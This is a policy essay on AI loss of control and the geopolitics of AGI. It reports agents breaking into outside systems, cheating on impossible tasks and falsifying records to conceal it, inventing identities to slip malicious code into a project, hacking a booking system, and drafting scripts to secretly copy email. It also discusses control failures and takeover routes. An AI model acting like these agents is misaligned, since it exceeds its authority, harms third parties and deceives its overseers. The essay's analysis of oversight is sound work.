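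After the July attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. It later reported a fourth case. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, Anthropic described further unintended actions on 9 October, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Several of these actions happened in ordinary use. Anthropic said the practical effects were minimal.

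Britain's AISI reported in August that agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, or about 8 per cent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to win approval, but the project's human maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no resulting real-world harm.

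AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and run them without the developers' cyber filters, so the 8 per cent figure is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would misbehave. But the number of runs is known, whereas most incident reports describe a failure without giving the number of uneventful runs. METR has collected 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from these incidents without knowing how many tasks those developers' agents completed.

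Agents have also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?* describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent hacked the booking system and cancelled another customer's place to move him up the waiting list.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, two days before the Council met. In its summary, the panel calls the Hugging Face attack one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of "one possible route" to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend. Researchers call this conflict misalignment.

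The brief's central argument is that misalignment differs from ordinary error. Errors caused by a lack of knowledge usually decrease as a system's abilities improve, but misalignment may get worse, because a more capable system is better at reaching the wrong goal and hiding what it did. According to passages in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief treats the July attack as an example of misalignment. The agents worked together to cheat, a goal OpenAI had not assigned, and tried to conceal the evidence.

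The attack is consistent with the argument that misalignment becomes more dangerous as models improve, but does not establish it. To do that, researchers would have to give weaker and stronger models the same impossible tasks and compare what they did. The brief also draws on wider research, and it is more confident about what happened in July than about the future. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and says only that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. It does not present this uncertainty as reassuring. The Associated Press, in an article carried by Netscape News, summarised the warning as a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, but "slight" is not an estimate by the panel.

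In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling", but gave as the "default interpretation" that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it.

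The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems and offered their methods as options, but made no recommendations. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern. This is the brief's most useful argument for a security body, and it does not depend on whether AGI is near.

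### Was it only bad security?

Many security specialists would go no further than the panel's default interpretation. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this reading, OpenAI gave persistent hacking programs impossible tasks, removed their filters, put them behind a weak barrier and ignored the alarms. Anthropic's misconfigured tests fit the same pattern. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that nothing like the science-fiction scenario of machines escaping human control had happened. He also suspects companies of advertising their products' capabilities.

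A good deal of evidence supports the security reading. The attack would probably not have happened if staff had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped. OpenAI says the safeguards around its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. The charge of advertising is weaker, since AISI sells no models and METR had access to the transcripts.

But poor security explains only how the agents could get out, not why they went on to attack another company and falsify their records. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. A national regulator could largely deal with the security problem by writing rules for test laboratories. The alignment problem will remain wherever people give agents real access and difficult goals, as happened in the case of the man who wanted a Pilates class.

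### Could anyone have stopped them?

Nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the attack on Hugging Face during the attack, because nobody there knew about it. Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why they ended. The attack therefore did not test whether people could have shut the agents down, though they probably could have. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the models kept running on OpenAI's own machines and never copied themselves elsewhere. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of noticing a problem.

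Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, nevertheless called these "significant loss of control events" (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). The panel's definition supports him because it covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain *or* stop an autonomous system. OpenAI failed to constrain its agents in June, closed one route in early July and failed to constrain them again three days later. The 2026 incidents would not qualify, however, if loss of control meant that nobody could switch the system off.

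The commentary in Eurasia Review proposes a more practical test, under which control fails when the people responsible cannot prevent, interrupt or contain a harmful action in the time available, whatever the machine intended. OpenAI failed this test in July, because it detected the activity six days after the break-in had ended. The systems fell short of most definitions of AGI, but slow detection was enough to let them do harm.

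### What would count as an incident

Governments that want to warn each other need to agree on what to report. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

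If comparable rules had applied between Washington and Canberra, the Australian case would have met Triolo's threshold but, on what is publicly known, not Chan's. A harm threshold keeps the number of reports low but excludes near misses, from which the aviation industry has learned a great deal. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Foreign ministries don't need to be told about an incident like that, but engineers in other countries might want to know.

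Governments could reserve urgent notices for unauthorised access to important systems abroad, and share other incidents in a periodic technical exchange. They should specify whether attempts also require urgent notice, because a government that reports only successful break-ins will often warn the affected country too late for it to protect itself.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

A government can warn another country only about incidents it knows of. Triolo says the United States and China would both first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on when to tell each other. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within fifteen days. Under a rule like that, state officials learn of an incident, but someone would still have to inform the country affected.

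The July dates show how a notification deadline could fail. Suppose a treaty gave the company 24 hours to tell its government, and the government another 24 to tell the victim. If the clock started when the company noticed something suspicious, on 19 July, Hugging Face would have heard by 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. By then it had already found the breach itself. A shorter deadline would have saved at most two days, so a duty to monitor agents while they run would have helped more.

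The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, offers a partial model. It requires a state to notify other states that an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and to say what happened, when and where. The model is only partial because neighbours can detect radiation with their own instruments, while a foreign AI agent may leave nothing that identifies its origin.

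### Does a state answer for a company's agent?

The actions of a private company's AI agent usually do not count as acts of a state. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, of bodies that exercise governmental authority, and of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It can also become responsible for someone else's conduct by adopting it as its own. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government told it to enter an Australian database, so the intrusion itself would not normally count as an act of the United States.

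The United States might still have failed in a duty of its own. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Because the duty depends on knowledge, a government that has never heard of an agent's behaviour has a good defence the first time. That defence is weaker after a summer of published incidents, particularly if the government chose not to require monitoring or reports. States disagree about how far this duty applies in cyberspace, and the relevant UN norm is voluntary.

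The AISI incident did less damage but is legally more awkward. AISI is part of the British government, so the government was running the agents that acted on the live internet. Under the 2001 articles, a state generally remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority or disobey instructions. A lawyer could argue that the same should apply to software an organ operates. Britain could answer that no foreign state suffered an injury and that, in its published view, international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. France takes the opposite view of sovereignty. The question of state responsibility will become more pressing as armies and intelligence services deploy agents.

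### Telling an accident from an attack

An agent's accidental intrusion can look much like espionage. The July agents used other people's credentials, took private code and tried to falsify records. A foreign ministry that found such activity on its network would have good reason to suspect an intelligence service. Investigators normally infer intent from what an intruder takes and when, but an agent looking for information about its own test may take the same files as a spy.

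The developer's records contain the best evidence. Wijk and colleagues could discuss motive only because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. A rival government is unlikely to receive such records, and if it did, it would have to consider whether someone had edited them, as some of the agents had already done. In a crisis, the victim would also have only hours to investigate, rather than the weeks this investigation took.

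Any agreement would also create an excuse, because a state that had hacked a ministry could blame a runaway agent and apologise. One remedy is to require a government that claims an accident to name the operator, stop the agent, preserve its records and let agreed outsiders examine them. A state with something to hide would hesitate to accept those conditions, but so might an innocent state if the company involved wanted to protect its secrets.

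### The US-China incident channel

The White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, alongside their new dialogue on AI. China's State Council confirmed this the next day in a statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had discussed rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). In its announcement, the White House did not say who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would require its use.

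Little was settled over the following weeks. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development. It would cover serious incidents involving each country's models, and the governments also planned to share good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models. From this description, it is unclear whether Beijing would have to report an incident, or would know about it, if criminals in a third country ran a downloaded Chinese model and it attacked an American hospital.

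The channel could still be useful in a crisis. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. But the channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Triolo thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A full American notice about the July attack would have revealed to Beijing that OpenAI had an unreleased model capable of breaking into another company, and possibly which unpatched software flaws the model had used. Officials could send a shorter warning that identified the affected systems and the operator, but they would have to agree on its contents in advance.

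## What AGI would change between states

The dangers described so far come from software that armies, hackers and AI companies already run. AGI, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work, might give one state lasting power over others. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones.

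In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, sorted the possible consequences of AGI into five problems. AGI might produce a decisive new weapon, or shift the balance of power as armies and economies adopted it. It might help people without expertise to build weapons of mass destruction, or act on its own outside human control. The race to build it might also cause a war before anyone succeeded.

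### A decisive new weapon

To give one state a decisive weapon, AGI would first have to come up with the idea. The state would then have to build and field the weapon before its rivals reacted, and the weapon would have to leave them unable to hit back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals without disabling their nuclear forces, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's power and water systems. With a "strategic monopoly", it could neutralise those forces as well, perhaps with sensors that located every submarine or a defence that stopped every missile.

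The last step, disarming a nuclear power, is the least plausible. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines would have to work the first time, and nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real opponent. Even a superintelligent adviser therefore could not reliably estimate the chances of success for a leader.

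The defender can also respond in many ways. It can deploy decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, and choose its moves by tossing a coin in private, which no computer could predict without information about the toss. If missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country the way traffickers smuggle drugs. North Korea has 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces protect it well against invasion. Fearon sees no reason why a rival's AGI would change that.

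Fearon accepts that these efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. A world in which states hid nuclear devices in each other's harbours would hardly be stable. His argument also applies only to the nine states that have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations have none, although some rely on an ally's. He agrees that AGI could help an army take territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. For most governments, then, subnuclear dominance is the more relevant danger.

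### A shift in the balance of power

AGI could also change the balance of power without a wonder weapon. A state that used it throughout its economy and armed forces might grow richer and fight better, and so gain influence over states that had adopted it less widely. Mitre told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it.

Which states would benefit from AGI depends partly on how AI changes warfare. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) advises the American military to use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack, and "mission command", in which junior officers decide how to carry out an order. Fearon guesses that better targeting would favour the defender on land, since attackers have to cross open ground.

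This depends on adoption, which is usually slow. An AI might design an excellent drone swarm in an afternoon, but people would still have to build factories, find suppliers, train crews and settle many small disputes about how to use it. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, expects that major armies and economies will take more than a few years to use AGI widely after it arrives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a thousand incremental steps that come faster in some fields than in others, so that no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. If they are right, rivals would have time to copy an advance or counter it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, therefore wants resilience and risk management at the core of national AI strategy.

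This objection is strong for anything that requires factories but weaker for software. As Maven showed, software can let a small team do the targeting work of a much larger one. An army that has already connected its sensors and databases can install a better model without building anything new, and a hacking unit needs even less infrastructure. Slow adoption makes sudden conquest unlikely, but a sudden advantage in intelligence or cyberattack remains possible.

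### AI that speeds up AI research

The objection also depends on the leading state and its rivals improving at roughly similar speeds. That might change if AI did the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and a developer that runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A rival three months behind would then be behind by what used to be two and a half years of work.

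AI might speed up research as a whole or only some of its tasks. If AI did a share *a* of the work in no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − *a*) times as fast. Automating half of the work would double the speed, and a tenfold gain would require automating 90 per cent. The work that AI does not speed up includes waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips, and adding more researchers, human or artificial, would not shorten that wait.

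In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It used its own models to rate the work. Even if the 26 per cent were a share of working time and Claude did that work instantly, Anthropic's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. But a rival would probably worry more about the growth since February. OpenAI said the same month that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

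An outside test was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that choosing a good experiment and interpreting its results remained harder to automate than writing the code. Recursive self-improvement would require all three.

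### Stolen models

A lead in AGI gives a state little advantage if a rival can copy the model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the Manhattan Project's security, and he concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even if the leader copied the precautions at Los Alamos.

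In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that a state able to keep stealing its rival's model weights might never fall far behind. But it would also need chips to run the models. With a tenth of its rival's computing power, it could run about a tenth as many copies of the same model, which matters a good deal if the copies do the research.

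No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have become public. However, OpenAI's own agents broke into parts of its research infrastructure in July 2026, which is a reason to doubt that the weights are safe. A company can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights, by training another model on its answers. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this with answers they collected from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

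Better security would help keep dangerous models from terrorists, but it would also leave a rival government less certain about what its opponent had built, and perhaps more afraid. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, makes the general point that progress on one of the five problems can worsen another.

### Who would control it

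AGI could also concentrate power inside a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A government or company whose AI did their work would depend on them less. Fearon cites research on "AI-enabled coups", in which a head of state, a general or the head of an AI project builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian government almost impossible to remove.

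For this to happen, a small group would have to keep exclusive control of the best systems while courts, armies and competitors failed to stop it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI gives only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full hacking ability, so a private company decides who may use it. But anyone can download other powerful models. Xiaomi says one of these, its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3 in September on an index of model ability by the research firm Artificial Analysis, when the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. That gap is not yet large enough to put one company in charge of everyone else.

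This problem has received attention at the UN that AGI has not. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides prepared in May for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, quotes Yoshua Bengio on the UN's scientific panel. Bengio said its members worried much more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about loss of control, which some considered hypothetical. Four months later the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, so the summer's incidents may have changed some minds.

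Racing to AGI to defend democracy could also undermine democracy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an American race assumes that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions imply a higher risk of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. If the technology were that decisive, whoever controlled it at home would be very hard to hold to account.

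### Weapons in more hands, and agents outside control

Two of the five problems have already begun without AGI. Models can explain how to make dangerous weapons, and Mitre expects agents to take over some of the tasks. The physical work is still the main obstacle. Novices in the 2025 laboratory trial did not complete its central tasks more often with AI, and AGI would remove that obstacle only if it could direct laboratory robots or hired technicians.

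Fearon nevertheless thinks this problem deserves more attention than wonder weapons. The United States and China would both suffer from an engineered epidemic, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both stood to lose from the spread of nuclear weapons. But biological research is harder to police than uranium because much of it is also useful in medicine.

Loss of control in its extreme form would require an AI system to adopt a goal that nobody intended, escape its developer's computers, obtain the money and chips to keep running, and resist being switched off. OpenAI's agents did something like the first of these in July, but they kept running on the company's own machines. The scenario is therefore weakest in its later steps, survival and resistance to shutdown, for which the year's incidents provide little evidence. Mueller thinks an AI is unlikely, at least in the near term,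 to seize weapons on a large scale and start a war by itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a slower route to losing control, in which no AI escapes. Companies and armies could hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they relied on the systems too heavily to switch them off. That could happen with AI well short of AGI. It depends on organisations letting the necessary human skills disappear, which they can avoid by paying to keep people trained.

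### When would a state strike first?

The fifth problem is instability. A government that expected AGI to give its rival lasting dominance might attack first, even if that expectation was wrong. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI therefore matter more for deterrence than the real rate of progress. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme because it feared the consequences of a Chinese bomb. It did not attack, and it has coexisted with a nuclear-armed China since 1964.

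A simple inequality shows how such a decision depends on beliefs. A strike is tempting when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the rival's project would lead to dominance, *L* is the loss this would cause, *q* is the chance that a strike would prevent it, and *C* is the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. Suppose a government sets *L* at 100 and *C* at 20, and gives a strike an even chance of working. It is then tempted if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40 per cent.

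| What the government believes | *q* | *p* | *L* | *q* × *p* × *L* | *C* | Tempted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance is unlikely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Dominance is as likely as not | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| As likely as not, but its own nuclear weapons would limit the loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30 | 7.5 | 20 | No |
| As likely as not, but the rival has dispersed its data centres | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 20 | No |
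| As likely as not, but retaliation would be severe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 40 | No |

The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between them matters. Nothing changes in the rival's laboratories between the first two rows. An alarming intelligence report or a chief executive's boast about superintelligence could be enough to move a government from one row to the other.

The problem is worse while protection is being built, because a rival may attack before the work is finished, even if the finished protection would deter it. Suppose the government in the second row learns that its rival is moving its data centres underground and that by next year a strike will have only a 20 per cent chance of working. A strike is worth 25 now and 10 next year, so the government has a reason to attack now.

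Since *q* × *p* cannot exceed 1, a government will never be tempted to strike if it expects a strike to do it at least as much harm as being dominated. Between nuclear powers, that harm, *C*, includes the chance of nuclear war, which is the main reason to expect restraint. But a leader who sees a choice between a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe through war and certain subjugation could still choose war.

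The inequality also leaves out a government's alternatives to striking, such as waiting for better information, negotiating, or stealing the technology. Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use, and that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control a private company's AGI. According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no moment of profound disadvantage in sight.

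*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) concludes that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This seems plausible, because a state that already had AGI might expect an attack to have a better chance of success and bring smaller losses. On this analysis, the state that has AGI deserves more attention than the frightened state falling behind, which is the subject of most discussion.

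Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that a faster and more transparent race could reduce that danger. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, argues that speed itself causes accidents because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Evidence from 2026 supports his view more than hers, since OpenAI resumed its cyber tests too soon in July. Kreps's argument for transparency is more useful than her argument for speed, because transparency would also reduce tension in a slow race.

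### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of attack to create stability. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any project that aimed at lasting dominance or risked losing control of a superintelligence, and so would not attempt one. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in reply.

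The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on its rival's developers. It might then degrade a training run, so that the finished model performed badly and nobody could be sure why. Next, it would launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building and, as a last resort, threaten targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is already the default situation, because data centres are easy to attack and very hard to protect. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground and cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they propose that governments agree on the ladder in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. They intend the arrangement to be temporary,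 giving governments time and a motive to develop verification.

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the likelihood of each. The claims are that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 per cent), that it then carries out sabotage that delays the American project by at least six months (60 per cent), and that the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three are true. The numbers are one researcher's opinion, but the argument needs all three claims to hold, and even if each were 80 per cent likely, the chance of that would be only about half.

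Mazarr's harsher criticism is that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious moment to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that AGI may have a "potentially unknowable threshold". Delaney replies that vague limits can deter too, and that a state could make its limits clear by starting with small acts of sabotage. Communicating limits this way is reasonable with cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other, but it would be risky with missiles.

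The nuclear comparison may also work against the proposal. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first. As Mazarr points out, MAIM depends on both sides being constantly ready to strike first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, ballistic attacks would be the only threat left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

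Accidents are another difficulty, because if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese training cluster the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might well mistake the break-in for the covert sabotage it would expect under MAIM.

Several researchers therefore prefer to reduce the incentive to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, stay near the frontier and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. Resilience lowers *q* and *L* in the inequality, and it doesn't require agreement on what AGI is or when it will arrive. But it is expensive, and dispersing data centres would create the same dangerous interval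 as burying them.

States can cooperate without trusting each other. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to AGI with game theory and finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the players take into account shared risks such as misuse and misalignment. Hatz describes one reading of the nuclear record that is consistent with this. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of nuclear technology, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The two superpowers agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later, once both were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

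A promise not to attack AI facilities has a closer precedent in the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The two countries have exchanged lists of these installations every January since 1992, even in years when they were close to war. A similar list of large data centres would give each side little information that satellites do not already provide. Supporters of MAIM could object that keeping such a promise would remove the threat of attack that is supposed to stop a race.

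## The case for keeping to systems in use

Many critics of an AGI agenda think security bodies should focus on the weapons, targeting software and hacking tools that people already use. Seven arguments support this view. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face weakened the claims that loss of control is mere speculation and that warnings about it are advertising. It had little effect on the arguments about deaths in current wars, the dangers of emergency politics, or poorer countries' access to the technology.

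### People are dying now

The simplest argument is that armies already use AI to help choose whom to attack, and people die as a result, whereas nobody has died because of AGI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 military systems from nine countries. Armies had deployed 14 of them by 2024, including the Russian Lancet, a drone that reportedly finds its own targets and has been widely used in Ukraine. The list is generous because it includes vehicles such as the Estonian THeMIS, which navigates by itself but may not select targets.

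Nobody knows how many additional deaths such software has caused. The Israeli military would have bombed Gaza without Lavender, though perhaps more slowly and with different victims. Even without a count, supporters of keeping to systems in use can argue that diplomats should deal with a harm they can investigate today before one that may never come.

Following "present harms first" as a general rule, though, would have prevented one of the CCW's successes. In 1995 its parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before such weapons had come into general use. The parties could agree partly because few armies depended on these lasers. Governments that have already invested in autonomous weapons are much harder to persuade, so a body that waits until a system kills people may find that powerful states will no longer give it up.

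The argument also supports a focus on narrow AI less than it seems to, because some systems in use are general-purpose. Claude is built into Maven, the American targeting programme, and hackers have used general-purpose models against real organisations. The argument does strongly support spending diplomats' time on targeting software, since armies use it in current wars and no forum has made rules for it.

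### Nobody can agree what AGI is

A body cannot easily regulate something it cannot define. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same term wrongly assume they have the same goal. They cite a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition differs greatly from the one in OpenAI's charter, and if a treaty used it, whether the treaty applied would depend on an accounting judgment.

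The paper is about how researchers choose their goals and does not discuss treaties, but its reasoning applies to them fairly well. It warns that vague goals allow "conceptual arbitrage", in which developers exploit different understandings of a goal to advance their own. A government could do the same by signing a ban on AGI and then insisting that its newest model is not AGI.

However, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, disagreement over definitions has also been one of the main barriers to regulating autonomous weapons, and many proposals depend on extreme thresholds such as "full autonomy". One influential definition, similar to a test China proposed in 2018, covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without any human intervention. A ban based on it would let armies keep nearly everything they now use. The CCW has still kept autonomous weapons on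 its agenda for years, so the lack of an agreed definition is not enough to disqualify a subject.

Security bodies have also acted without definitions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council required every state to suppress the financing of terrorism, but its resolution 1373 did not define the term. UN members still have not agreed on a comprehensive definition. Leaving terrorism undefined let the Council act quickly, but it also let some governments prosecute journalists and political opponents as terrorists. That abuse is a reason for security bodies to hesitate before regulating a subject they have not defined.

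Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a contested idea can be useful. They cite work on privacy, a concept whose disputed meaning helps it adapt to new technology. They also accept that a problem like the climate crisis may need a strong consensus. Their main advice, to be specific, still holds. It is a good reason to keep the term "AGI" out of a resolution, but it does not justify ignoring what agents did in 2026.

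### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the most developed case against planning around superintelligence. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can control and whose effects will take decades to unfold. They argue that a new ability changes little until companies build products around it and other organisations change how they work. In their view, the main risks arise when people deploy a system, and most defences belong at that stage too.

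Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which they wrote later, explains that "normal" does not mean predictable. They want institutions to prepare for effects nobody foresaw and not to rely on "the false comfort of prediction". In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they sum up their view of AGI by saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, security bodies would be mistaken to wait for AGI to arrive before acting.

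Slow adoption is reassuring about jobs but much less so about attacks, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker does not have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. Programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. But defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and security improved. In biology, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the buyer used AI.

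Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep a dangerous ability out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation could work because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A restriction that delays access by a few months is useful only if defenders use that time to prepare. To make the restriction last, governments would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps limit where researchers could travel. But Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every measure aimed at developers. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time, and they call controls on chip exports a modest intervention.

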